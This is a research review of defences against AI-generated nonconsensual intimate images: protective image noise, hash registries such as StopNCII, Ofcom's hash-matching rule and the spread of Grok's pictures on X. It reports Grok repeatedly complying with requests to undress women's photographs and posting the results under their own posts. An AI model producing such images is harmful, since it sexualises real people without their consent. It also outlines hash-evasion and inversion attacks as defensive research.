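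Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues introduced PhotoGuard, which made the approach well known, in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). They compared edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The two versions of PhotoGuard scored 0.58 and 0.50, while random noise of the same strength scored 0.75, so the noise has to be chosen for the model.

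PhotoGuard and three later methods choose it in different ways:

- PhotoGuard makes the model's compressed internal version of the photograph resemble that of another image, such as a plain grey one. Its stronger and more expensive version steers the finished edit towards a chosen target.
- DiffusionGuard disrupts the first step of noise removal, because Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, found that inpainting models already draw fine details such as faces at that step. It also varies the shape of the edited region during the calculation.
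- AdvPaint, by Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AdvPaint*, disrupts attention, the part of the model that relates areas of the picture to one another and to the words of the request.
- DiffVax trains a separate network that produces the noise for any photograph in a single pass, which avoids repeating the long calculation.

How well the protective noise works depends on which part of the photograph someone edits, because the model replaces the pixels in that region and discards any noise there. Choi and colleagues tested DiffusionGuard on 42 images, 32 of them celebrity portraits and the rest animals and objects. When the edited region was the one used to calculate the noise, a score for how well the edit followed the instruction fell by 5.45 points, from 24.40. For other regions it fell by 2.45 points, from 24.29, which is less than half as much, even though the method was designed to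 cope with different regions.

The edits in such tests also had little in common with nudification. A typical edit changed the scene around the person, for example to a gaming convention, and left the body unchanged.

### The BODYBENCH audit

*BODYBENCH* (2026) is the first test of these defences against nudification. Qiwei and colleagues used an image generator to make 648 pictures of clothed adults, so that the test would not produce sexual pictures of real people. They made three pictures for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four backgrounds. They then protected the pictures with each of the four methods and tried to nudify them with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

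They measured the sexualisation, naturalness and recognisability of each result. The sexualisation score, *S*, is a number between 0 and 1 for the amount of bare skin, plus 1 if the detector NudeNet found an exposed body part. They scored naturalness with a model trained on people's preferences between pictures, and recognisability by comparing the face with the original. The main score, DefenseScore, depends only on sexualisation and equals 1 − *S*/2, so 1 means no detected nudity or bare skin and 0 means the most sexualised result possible.

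The table gives the scores when each method protected the photograph against an edit of the body.

| Protection | Edited region exactly as assumed | Slight mismatch | Larger mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

AdvPaint's best score, 0.951, came when its noise was designed for the exact region to be edited, which someone protecting a photograph can't know in advance. When the researchers designed the noise for one kind of region and edited another, every method scored about 0.40 or lower, except for versions of DiffVax with plainly visible noise.

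Even an unprotected photograph scored 0.49 when the edited region matched the body exactly, probably because the model often made a poor nude under those conditions. A score of 0.40 therefore does not mean 40% protection. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored below 0.49, so on this measure they were worse than no protection.

With a slight mismatch, AdvPaint scored 0.74 against 0.15 for an unprotected photograph, a bigger advantage than it had when the match was exact. It kept a small lead at the larger mismatch. Qiwei and colleagues emphasise how sharply AdvPaint's score fell, but the method made nudification harder in every case in the table.

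Making nudification harder may not be enough to protect the person in the photograph. With an exact match, AdvPaint's average sexualisation score was 0.098, so NudeNet can have found an exposed body part in at most about 10% of the results. With a slight mismatch, the average was 0.523, so the share could be as high as 52%. If half of the attempts succeed, an abuser can try again after a poor result. The true rates may be higher because the noise sometimes made NudeNet count bare skin as clothing.

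PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint also damaged the face. Recognisability fell from about 0.6 for unprotected photographs to about 0.1 in most of their results. This gives little protection on a social network, because an image posted in reply to a woman's own photograph is obviously meant to show her, even if the face is distorted.

The audit tested only one older editing model and one style of picture, a full-length view of a standing person in a long-sleeved shirt and jeans. The four methods were designed for that model, so the test favoured them in that respect. The researchers expect the noise to work less well on the newer models that many nudification services use. They didn't test what happens if someone tries to remove the noise first.

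The audit also undermines the measurements in earlier papers. Those papers often measured a defence by how much the edit of a protected photograph differed, pixel by pixel, from the edit of the original, but an edit can differ greatly from the expected one and still be a nude picture of the same person. Across the results in *BODYBENCH*, two common measures of this kind had correlations of −0.16 and −0.18 with the DefenseScore, so each explained only about 3% of its variation.

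### Noise against commercial editors

Built-in generators pose a different problem because the person protecting a photograph doesn't have a copy of the model. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) notes that noise made for one model often fails against others. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested PhotoGuard and several newer methods on the commercial editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The noise disrupted the open model it was made for but gave almost no protection against the commercial ones.

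MIRAGE protects photographs by triggering the commercial editors' own checks on uploads. It adds noise that makes a harmless photograph resemble forbidden content to the checking software, although it still looks normal to a person. The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' checks, so they chose noise that fooled several open models at once, assuming it would also fool the companies' software. Imitating sexually explicit content worked best, because the companies moderate it most strictly.

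In June 2026 this led the three editors to refuse more than 88% of requests, and almost no edits got through on OpenAI's. Recompressing, resizing or screenshotting the pictures, as often happens online, made no difference. The lowest refusal rate after any simple processing was about 72%, but that test used 48 photographs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 83%.

Nasery and colleagues tested ordinary edits, such as moving a person into an office, so the results don't show how often MIRAGE would stop nudification. A sexual request might be easier to block, since both the sexual content and MIRAGE's protection could trigger a refusal. Determined users with more technical skill were much better at getting around the protection. One countermeasure reduced refusals to 12.5% on Google's and xAI's editors, although it also altered the person's appearance.

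MIRAGE's noise might also lead social networks to hide or remove a woman's photograph as pornography, because they use similar classifiers to check uploads. Nasery and colleagues didn't test this, but classifiers already wrongly flag women's pictures more often than men's. The protection could also stop working without warning if a company updated its checks.

The two kinds of noise also protect against different tools. MIRAGE works only if the operator checks photographs, so it does nothing against a nudification site with no rules. PhotoGuard-style noise might work against such a site, but only if the site uses a model similar to the one the noise was designed for. A person who wanted both would have to fit them within the same small limit on visible changes.

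Research on the older approach continues with *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which chooses noise that disrupts many possible edits at once, so that the protection doesn't depend on guessing the instruction. The October paper reports that SPIN beat the competing methods on all six measures with two image editors, including on instructions not used to choose the noise. SPIN pushes the result away from the edit an unprotected photograph would have produced, but the *BODYBENCH* results suggest that a test against nudification should also check whether the new result is still sexual.

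A platform with a built-in generator doesn't need noise to protect the photographs on its own network, because it can refuse to edit them. Noise is useful because it stays with a picture when someone saves it and takes it to another service. Salman and colleagues argued that the companies developing the models should implement and support this protection, rather than leave it to individual users.

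### Whether researchers have studied the wrong harm

Three of the *BODYBENCH* researchers also co-wrote *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026). This position paper argues that computer scientists have mostly built tools to protect people who see a deepfake, and have neglected the person it depicts. Viewers need to know whether a picture is real, but a woman whose photograph someone has nudified already knows it is fake, and proving that to others doesn't remove the picture.

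Researchers examined 39 highly cited papers on defences against deepfakes, published between 2020 and 2025, and found that 34 did not mention nonconsensual sexual imagery. The other five mentioned it in passing, and none described a defence designed for it.

The way they selected the papers probably exaggerates the gap. Their search required words such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark", which favours tools for identifying fakes and could miss papers on protective noise. Choosing the most cited papers also favours older work, much of it from before diffusion models made nudification easy. However, the criticism doesn't depend on the count of 39 papers, because the *BODYBENCH* audit found a similar gap in research on protective noise, where developers had tested their methods on changes to the scenery.

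The paper's estimate of the problem's scale is weaker. Qiwei and colleagues suggest that this imagery probably accounts for more than half of all use of generative AI, but they rely partly on Bouchaud's count of Grok's pictures, which can't support a claim about generative AI as a whole.

Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that work on detecting deepfakes still reflects fears from 2017 to 2019 about fake videos of public figures. The expected surge in such videos did not come in 2024, and intimate images made by people's peers, voice-cloning scams and emotional fraud became the main harms instead. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles told Lawfare that one of the main harms of such intimate images is the use of a person's likeness without consent.

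Labelling a sexual picture as AI-made may stop viewers from being deceived, but the picture stays online. Qiwei and colleagues warn that a label might also protect the person who posted it, if the platform treats honesty about the use of AI as compliance with its rules. They recommend that detectors alert the platform privately so that it can hide the picture or send it for review. If a hidden picture turns out to be consensual, the platform can usually restore it, but it can't make people forget an abusive picture they have already seen.

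Labels can also hurt victims of leaked photographs. Someone whose real intimate picture is circulating may be able to say that it is fake, but a public detector that marks the picture as authentic takes away that defence.

The position paper supports further work on protective noise, although its researchers accept that skilled abusers can defeat it. They argue that noise still makes abuse harder. A teenager or former partner who can now make a picture in minutes might give up if the first attempts failed, and such casual abusers account for much of the harassment. Critics answer that weak protection gives victims false hope and may encourage them to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

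The friction argument holds only if defeating the noise takes effort. In the *BODYBENCH* tests, however, the damaging mismatch came from a routine step in editing software, which an abuser could trigger without knowing the photograph was protected. That kind of noise adds little friction for casual users. The argument is stronger for MIRAGE, because ordinary processing mostly left its protection intact and the countermeasures that defeated it required technical skill.

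## Hash registries and repeat uploads

Refusals, output classifiers and likeness protection are meant to keep an abusive picture from appearing at all. Once a picture has appeared, people can save it and post it again on the same network or another. Hash registries deal with these repeat uploads. The best known registry for adults is StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL developed with Meta and has run since late 2021.

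### One picture through StopNCII

If a stranger uses a built-in generator to undress a woman in a photograph and the result appears beneath her post, she has to save a copy of it to use the registry. According to the registry's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, she must also be the person in the image, so a friend can't submit it for her. She must be over 18 both now and in the image, and appear nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act.

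A person reporting an image to StopNCII selects the file on its website. Their device computes the hash and sends it to the registry, and the image stays on the device. StopNCII gives them a case number and a PIN without asking for their name. If the person loses these, nobody can restore them, and the person can no longer check on the case or withdraw it.

StopNCII sends the hash to participating companies, which compare it with hashes of the pictures their users upload. A platform that does this in real time can block a picture before anyone sees it, according to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*. *How StopNCII.org Works* explains that companies remove only pictures that violate their own policies on intimate images, so a match doesn't lead to automatic removal everywhere. When the registry launched, SWGfL said specialised teams at Facebook and Instagram would examine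 matches, remove the pictures that broke the rules and then verify the hash.

Companies need this review because StopNCII never receives the image. It can't confirm that the person who submitted a hash is in the image, or that the image is sexual. Someone could submit the hash of a news photograph or a performer's lawful work to get it taken down.

Unlike an output classifier, a registry entry provides evidence about consent, because somebody has claimed to be the person in the picture and objected to it. A false claim at worst wastes a reviewer's time or gets a lawful picture taken down.

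According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, people can submit a deepfake if it shows them nude or semi-nude and they have access to it. This contradicts a 2025 Engadget report that the registry doesn't work for AI-generated images. The FAQ's definition of an intimate image also covers underwear and sexual poses. Even so, many edits like those in the Delft sample, such as pictures that put a woman in tighter clothes or thinner fabric, may not meet the registry's conditions, or a reviewer may decide that they don't break the platform's rules.

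### How PDQ compares two pictures

StopNCII uses two perceptual hashes for photographs, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ. Meta released PDQ as open source in 2019.

PDQ first reduces a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values. It then uses a mathematical transform to describe the grid as a mixture of light and dark patterns, from broad to fine. PDQ keeps 256 of the broader patterns and records a 1 for each one whose value is above the median and a 0 for each of the rest. The result is a 256-bit hash (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*). PDQ also produces a quality score, which is low for pictures with too little detail to compare reliably.

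Software compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their hashes differ, a count called the Hamming distance. The made-up example below uses hashes of only 16 bits and treats a distance of 2 or less as a match.

| Picture | Hash | Distance from the reported picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported picture | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 | |
| The same picture after recompression | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 | Match |
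| An unrelated picture | 0010 1110 1010 1100 | 7 | No match |

Recompression changed the fine detail slightly, and one of the pattern values moved across the median. The unrelated picture differs in almost half of its bits, as expected if each bit had an even chance of agreeing.

The PDQ hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of their 256 bits on average. A common rule counts two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31 bits (12%). Kazempourradi and colleagues use this limit to match video frames. StopNCII's FAQ doesn't specify a limit, so its partners may use different ones.

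For videos, StopNCII uses MD5, a cryptographic hash that produces a completely different code after any change to the file. It therefore matches exact copies of a video but not copies that a platform or phone has compressed again, so SWGfL advises people to submit a few screenshots of the video too. This limitation matters more as generators begin to turn photographs into video as well as edit them.

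### Take It Down, for images of people under 18

StopNCII doesn't accept images of anyone under 18, even if the person pictured is now an adult. It refers these people to Take It Down, a service run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. Despite its name, the service is unrelated to the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

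| | StopNCII | Take It Down |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | SWGfL, United Kingdom | NCMEC, United States |
| Age of the person in the image | 18 or over | Under 18 |
| Age of the person reporting | 18 or over | Any |
| Hash for photographs | PDQ and PhotoDNA | PDQ |
| What leaves the device | The hash | The hash |
| Published volume | 2 million images by November 2025 | 89,000 hashes in 2023 |

Take It Down received more than 48,000 reports in 2023, with an average of nearly two hashes each, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers also worked out from the website's code that it uses PDQ. Participating companies scan their "public or unencrypted platforms", according to NCMEC's *Participating Online Platforms*. StopNCII doesn't cover encrypted services either.

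The person depicted knows when she posted the original photograph and how old she was, so neither registry has to estimate her age from the picture the way a classifier does.

Take It Down relies on people who choose to report images of themselves, whereas NCMEC and similar organisations compile the older hash lists that platforms use to find known child sexual abuse material. A company that finds a match on those lists must report it to NCMEC, which coordinates with the police.

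### Why a new picture passes the first time

A hash registry can match only images that someone has reported. A newly generated image has no hash in the registry, so it passes the check. A second image made from the same photograph and prompt also passes, because the generator starts from new random noise and produces a different body.

The nearest available test suggests that PDQ would miss most new edits of a photograph even after someone had reported the first. Kazempourradi and colleagues worked with product photographs, searching a registry for recoloured or remounted versions of pictures already in it. PDQ matched the new version to the registered picture in 31 of 216 searches (14%), while a neural network trained to recognise copies matched 139 (64%). Recolouring a product is only a rough stand-in for replacing a clothed body, and two edits of one photograph may still look alike to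 PDQ because the face and background don't change.

Every picture therefore has to be reported. StopNCII accepts up to 20 files at a time and doesn't let people add more to an existing case. If a group of strangers made 30 pictures of a woman, she would have to find and save all 30 and open two cases, and anyone could make another picture in less time than that would take her.

The StopNCII registry collected hashes of 2 million images in its first four years, while the Grok account generated up to an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Many of the Grok images would not qualify for the registry, but no process that depends on individual victims submitting files could have kept up.

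A registry can also protect someone before a picture circulates. If a former partner or a blackmailer threatens to post an image and she has her own copy, she can submit its hash, and the first upload to any participating platform will match. She can't do this when a built-in generator posts its results immediately, because she learns of the picture only when it is already public.

Hash registries can still protect victims against later copies. This is worth having because victims describe not knowing where a picture will turn up next as part of the harm, but nobody has measured how many views of AI-made pictures come from the first post and how many from copies.

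### Hashing the generator's own output

A network that runs a generator already has every picture it makes, so it doesn't need the victim to save a file and visit another website. After a single report, it could do several things:

- It could add the picture's hash to an internal list and block anyone who uploads it again.
- It could search for copies that users have already posted.
- It could pass the hash to StopNCII. According to SWGfL, partners that identify abusive images can share them with the registry, which passes them on to the other partners.
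- It could hash the source photograph and refuse any further edits of it.

Blocking edits of registered source photographs would do the most to address the registry's central limit, which is that each new edit has a new hash. Edits often start from the same photograph, and its hash stays the same. The block would usually stop people copying the first request in a thread, since most would be using the photograph at the top of it. Someone could still get around it with a different picture of the same woman or a heavily cropped one.

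There is no public evidence that any social network hashes its own generator's pictures to block repeat uploads. X's risk reports, as Bouchaud summarises them, describe hashing that detects known images and don't mention Grok by name. The nearest example is OpenAI, which said at Sora's launch that it kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to the app. Tracing would help investigators but would not by itself block repeat uploads.

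In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) propose that companies hash every image their generators make and store the hashes in a shared, encrypted database. Anyone could submit a picture and find out which generator it came from. Several organisations would each hold part of the decryption key, so none could read the database alone. The database is meant for tracing where pictures came from, but a platform could also use it to recognise reported ones.

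The proposal depends on DinoHash, a 96-bit hash that Singhi and colleagues derived from a neural network and found more robust than existing methods. In a later independent test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, DinoHash recognised 23.7% of altered copies at the strict false-match rate that a large registry requires, less than half of PDQ's share. It ranked the right original first more often than PDQ did, so its weakness is in distinguishing true matches from chance resemblances with so few bits.

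### Ordinary changes to a picture

People change pictures when they share them, usually without meaning to evade detection. Apps compress files, and users crop pictures or take screenshots. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested how well 21 image-matching methods handle such changes. They took 2,000 product photographs from a registry of almost 99,000, altered each one in many ways and searched the registry for the original. They set each method's threshold so that unrelated pictures would match about once in ten million comparisons.

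| Method | What it is | Altered copies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 256-bit hash | 49.5% |
| PDQ, also checking mirrored and quarter-turned versions | 256-bit hash | 54.6% |
| DINOv2-B | General-purpose neural network | 65.0% |
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | Neural network trained to recognise copies | 75.5% |

The 49.5% is an average over the changes the researchers selected, so it doesn't mean half of real repeat uploads would get through. PDQ almost always recognised a picture after compression, resizing or a change of brightness, and saving and reposting a picture usually alters it no more than that.

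PDQ is weak against geometric changes because it describes where a picture's light and dark areas are, and moving them changes the hash. After a centred crop that kept 70% of each side (about half of the picture), PDQ found none of the originals, while a general-purpose neural network found 91% and a specialised one 98%. PDQ also found none after a tilt a few degrees larger than a careless photographer might produce. When the researchers placed a picture inside a screenshot template, the best method found 18% of the originals, and none of the hashes found any.

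SWGfL warns in its FAQ that the original hash may not match a picture after someone crops it or adds a filter, and that people need to hash the new version separately. This is a serious gap because screenshots and crops are common on social networks. Anyone who has only a screenshot should remove the borders before hashing it, without cropping the picture itself.

These results come from photographs of products, often against plain backgrounds, and no one has published the same test for intimate images. The benchmark also leaves out PhotoDNA for licensing reasons.

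Switching to a better hashing method would be harder for StopNCII than for a company that keeps its pictures. The registry can't compute new hashes for the 2 million images it covers, because it never received them. SWGfL tells people that they may delete an image once they have its hash, so many could not submit it again. Partners could compute new hashes for the copies they find in review, but images nobody has yet uploaded would keep only their old ones.

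### Deliberate changes

Some people alter a picture so that its hash no longer matches, keeping the change too small for viewers to notice. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight neural-network hashes, the kind that copes best with cropping. Attackers who knew everything about the hash and the matching rule evaded it in 98.6% of attempts on average. Those without access to the hash's internal workings succeeded in 20.6%.

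The gap shows how much depends on keeping the hashing method secret. A network that keeps its model private faces a figure closer to the second, while a shared registry has to give its method to every partner and, if hashing happens on the victim's device, to every visitor. Neither percentage applies directly to PDQ, which is not among the eight hashes, but its code is public, and earlier research showed that attackers could evade both PDQ and PhotoDNA.

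Sun and colleagues also built a defence, DualShield, which reduced the two rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. Before a picture goes online, DualShield adds an imperceptible change that makes later copies easier to match. Then, for each upload, it compares many slightly noisy versions of the two pictures and uses the majority result.

StopNCII could not use the first part of DualShield for abusive images, because an abuser makes and posts the picture before the victim can change anything. A built-in generator could use it, since the network controls the first publication of every picture the generator makes. The second part needs the reference picture or many hashes of noisy versions of it. A generator's operator has the picture, while StopNCII would have to ask each victim's device for many hashes instead of one. DualShield also made some hashes worse at recognising pictures after ordinary changes.

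Most people who repost abusive images are unlikely to go to this trouble, so for them the rates for cropping and screenshots are a better guide to how often the registry will fail.

### False matches

If each of PDQ's 256 bits were an independent coin toss, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ by 31 bits or fewer about once in 10^37 comparisons. Real pictures share layouts, such as a person centered on a light background, so false matches are much more common than that.

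As with face matching, a longer list produces more false matches. At the benchmark's rate of one false match per ten million comparisons, a registry of 2 million hashes would produce about 200,000 false matches per million innocent uploads, more than any platform could review. Reducing that to 20 would require a rate of one in 100 billion.

Tightening the threshold usually lowers recall, but sometimes only slightly. When Kazempourradi and colleagues made it ten times stricter, the share of altered copies recognised fell from 71.2% to 69.7% for one specialised network and from 61.2% to 57.1% for a general-purpose one.

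Near-copies cause most of the difficulty in matching. In the product catalogue, these included the same artwork on cases for different phone models. Before the researchers removed such pairs, every method recognised less than a quarter of altered copies, because the threshold had to be strict enough not to match near-copies with each other.

If a platform matches reported nudified images too loosely, it could flag the original photograph that the victim posted herself, because the two share the same face, background and composition. The 14% result for PDQ on altered product photographs suggests that this could happen sometimes, and the better copy-detection methods would make it more likely. A reviewer would immediately see that the original was harmless, which is another reason not to remove matches automatically. A company that owns the generator could avoid this mistake because it has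 a record of the source picture.

False matches can also be deliberate. In earlier studies that Hawkes and colleagues review, researchers made harmless pictures whose hashes matched those of forbidden ones, for PDQ, PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash. Someone could use this technique to get an innocent post taken down if no person looked at it first.

### What a hash reveals about the picture

StopNCII and Take It Down ask people to trust that nobody can turn a hash back into the image. NCMEC's website told users that images "cannot be reverse engineered" from the hash values. Hawkes and colleagues tested this claim for PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and a simpler hash. They computed the hashes of 1,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and trained a neural network to produce the face from the hash. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics processor from 2015.

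Given hashes of faces it had not seen, the network produced pictures with roughly the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background. Hawkes and colleagues concluded that platforms should protect hashes almost as carefully as the original images. They wrote to NCMEC twice in the second half of 2023, received no answer and found the website unchanged.

The PDQ measurements are weaker than this conclusion implies. The researchers hashed each reconstructed face and counted how many bits matched the original's hash. With PDQ, an average of 54.8% matched, compared with about 50% for two unrelated pictures. Because guessing would also give about 50%, that level of agreement does not show that the network recovered half of the picture's features, as the researchers argue. The best PDQ reconstruction matched 69.5% of the bits, leaving 78 different. The usual limit is 31,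 so PDQ would not recognise it as a copy.

The test was also easier than the real task in one respect. All the training pictures were similar portraits, so the network could produce a plausible face from very little information, while intimate pictures vary much more in pose and framing. However, the researchers had little computing power, and someone with more could probably do better. The evidence against PhotoDNA is stronger. Reconstructions from its 1,152-bit hashes agreed with the originals on 74% of bits, averaged over three ways of measuring, compared with 60% for PDQ.

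Earlier evidence on whether hashes reveal what is in an image was mixed. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) recounts that Microsoft had said nobody could reverse PhotoDNA hashes and that a blog post challenged this. Two studies found that NeuralHash codes could reveal what kind of object a picture showed, while another found that PhotoDNA resisted such attempts.

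Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit a hash only if the image is already online or they have serious reason to think that someone will soon upload it. A woman whose fabricated picture is already visible beneath her own post meets that condition, and she risks very little by submitting a hash because it reveals less than the picture does. Submitting a hash is riskier for someone who wants to protect private photographs that nobody has leaked.

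Private set intersection would reduce the risk for everyone. It lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. A platform would then learn only the hashes of pictures it already holds. Existing methods are too slow for companies with billions of images, and Hawkes and colleagues had yet to design one for this use.

### Who takes part

Facebook and Instagram were StopNCII's first partners. TikTok and Bumble joined in December 2022, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). By late 2024, SWGfL listed twelve partners, including Reddit, Threads, Snap, OnlyFans, Pornhub and Microsoft's Bing, and announced two more. Bumble was no longer on the list. Bluesky and two others joined in November 2025, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025).

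Google announced in September 2025 that it would use the hashes to keep reported images out of its search results. Critics had complained that it was slow. Google was then testing the technology and expected to start "over the next few months", but it did not immediately join the official partner list. Removing a picture from search results doesn't delete it from the site that hosts it, but makes it much harder for an employer or acquaintance to find by searching for a name.

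X also takes part in StopNCII. It was not on SWGfL's list of partners in late 2024, but SWGfL called it a partner when criticising it over Grok, and X describes its use of StopNCII's hashes in its risk reports. Taking part could not have prevented the surge, because the pictures were new. SWGfL treated the episode as a failure to enforce X's existing rules against nonconsensual and manipulated images. It is unclear whether X checks only users' uploads against StopNCII's hashes or also the pictures that Grok posts.

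StopNCII's registry covered 1 million images in late 2024. A year later it covered 2 million from more than 785,000 cases, or about 2.5 images per case. Hürriyet Daily News' *Digital tool to combat spread of private images* gave the same totals on 3 December 2026, when StopNCII launched in Türkiye, so they were probably a year old by then.

That article also credits StopNCII with helping to remove more than 300,000 pieces of content, but the registry's home page attributes those removals to the Revenge Porn Helpline, SWGfL's service for victims. The Helpline opened in 2015, six years before the registry, so the figure doesn't measure hash matching.

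To judge how well the registry works, readers would need to know how many uploads matched, how many of those the platforms removed and how many were mistakes. SWGfL's anniversary announcement doesn't include these figures. *Programme Partners*, which sets out what companies get and do as members, covers technical support, working groups and a public listing, but includes no duty to publish matches. The "2 million images protected" figure counts what people have submitted. Some of those images could never have been uploaded to a platform, and others could have circulated in cropped form the whole time.

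### Ofcom's hash-matching measure

The United Kingdom has moved from voluntary membership towards regulation. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, consulted on hash matching for intimate images in June 2025 and confirmed the measure in May 2026, ahead of other proposals in the same package. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services detect intimate image abuse by matching hashes against a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The measure came into force on 30 September 2026.

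The hash-matching measure is part of Ofcom's codes of practice, which recommend ways to meet the legal duties in the Online Safety Act. A company may use a different method if that method also prevents users from encountering nonconsensual sexual images. After a match, the company still has to judge whether the picture is illegal, so the measure keeps the review step that StopNCII's partners use.

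Ofcom argues that some companies already use hash matching, that the evidence suggests it is effective, and that wider use would reduce how much abuse people share and see. Ofcom doesn't quantify the effect in its summary. The benchmarks support a narrower claim, that hash matching reliably finds plain copies of reported pictures but misses most cropped ones, and finds new pictures only by luck. Ofcom also cites the spread of generative AI as a reason to act, although hash matching can't catch newly generated pictures until someone reports them.

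On 9 September, three weeks before the measure took effect, Ofcom (2026) warned companies to prepare and opened a programme to check compliance. The programme concentrated on pornography and messaging services because Ofcom considers them especially likely to carry such images. On 26 October it opened investigations into two adult services, which it did not name because of the nature of the sites (Ofcom, *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026). By then it had contacted 25 high-risk services. Several were installing StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK.

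Blocking a site makes it hard to open in the UK, but a victim's picture stays up for everyone else, so a block satisfies the regulator more than it helps her. The focus on messaging is a separate problem because StopNCII doesn't work on encrypted services. A company that can't read its users' messages can't compare the pictures in them with a list on its servers.

Ofcom had announced no findings against either service by late October, and its programme doesn't single out networks with built-in generators. So it will take longer to learn whether the measure changes anything on a network like X, which was already a StopNCII partner when the abuse began.

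SWGfL wants the government to go further, and supports amendments by Baroness Owen, a member of the House of Lords, that would create a regulated framework for hashing with an authoritative source of hashes. SWGfL operates StopNCII, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is reasonable because a victim shouldn't have to work out which companies belong to which list. Authoritative lists have existed for years for child sexual abuse material, and Ofcom has since extended hash matching for that material to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

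## Public posting, spread and removal

A platform can match copies of an abusive picture only after somebody has reported it, and by then other people may have seen it, saved it or asked for one like it. Public posting could make this worse because the picture appears under the depicted person's own post, onlookers can copy the request, recommendation systems can show the result to strangers, and copies can stay online after the original is removed. Researchers have some data on how long such pictures stay online, but almost none on how widely they spread.

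### The audience beneath the original post

Someone who makes a picture with a separate tool has to find people to show it to, and few may see it. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested X's reporting system by posting 50 AI-made nude pictures of invented women, with popular pornographic hashtags, from ten new accounts. The accounts had about 34 followers each. Over three weeks, the posts averaged 8.2 views and received no likes, comments or reposts.

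If a stranger with no followers asks Grok for an edit in the replies to a photograph a woman has posted, people who know her can see the result. The image may harm her more if ten colleagues see it than if ten thousand strangers do.

Nobody outside X has published view counts for Grok's pictures, so their typical audience size is unknown. Some replies appear far down long threads, and many of the people targeted have small accounts.

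Public posting also makes the person depicted more likely to find out. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January about a sexualised picture of herself. Someone whose picture circulates in a private group may never get the chance to object.

### Whether people copied one another

The best-known evidence of imitation is the jump in Grok's output, from 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini post to more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it. *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson) puts the peak at nearly 600,000 images a day. According to Techdirt, Musk was himself copying another user, who had asked Grok to put a bikini on the actor Ben Affleck in a well-known photograph; Musk then had Grok replace Affleck's head with his own.

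Suppose, as a simple model, that copying caused the whole rise and that each picture, including the copies, led viewers to request *r* more on average. A starting number *n* would then grow to *n*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *n* / (1 − *r*). For 311,762 pictures to become 4.4 million, *r* must be about 0.93. If a design change had made people a tenth less likely to copy, *r* would have been about 0.84 and the total about 1.9 million, less than half as many.

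Musk's post could explain the totals equally well. His audience is huge, and the post could have prompted millions of requests directly, with hardly any requesters copying one another. In that case, making copying harder would have changed little. Press coverage, the new edit button and the holiday may also have added to the totals. To separate these causes, researchers would need X's records of who had seen a Grok picture before asking for one, so they could compare those users with similar users who had not.

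Public posting may lead users to imitate one another. Harlan and colleagues cite research showing that people learn a community's norms by watching how others behave and what happens to them. In early January, X users could watch Grok repeatedly comply with requests while the platform's owner joined in. The research is about online communities in general, though, and nobody has tested it on Grok's users.

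### Recommendations and reposts

X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that a four-day surge of traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. Conger and colleagues note that he didn't mention Grok's images. The four days overlap with the surge in those images, but big news events also bring people to X, so it isn't clear whether the images caused the traffic or whether X's recommendation system promoted them.

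Harlan and colleagues argue that recommendation systems amplify such pictures because they favour whatever people react to. They cite a field experiment in which people who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. A system that rewards clicks would presumably show more of those posts. However, the experiment concerned toxic posts in general, and opening the comments is different from sharing a picture. Harlan and colleagues also warn that a victim may boost her picture by searching for it, which is plausible but unmeasured.

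The comparisons of scale that appeared in January don't settle the matter either. At its peak in 2023, MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people, far fewer items than Grok posted in a day. This compares only the number of items, so a picture with eight views counts the same as one with a million.

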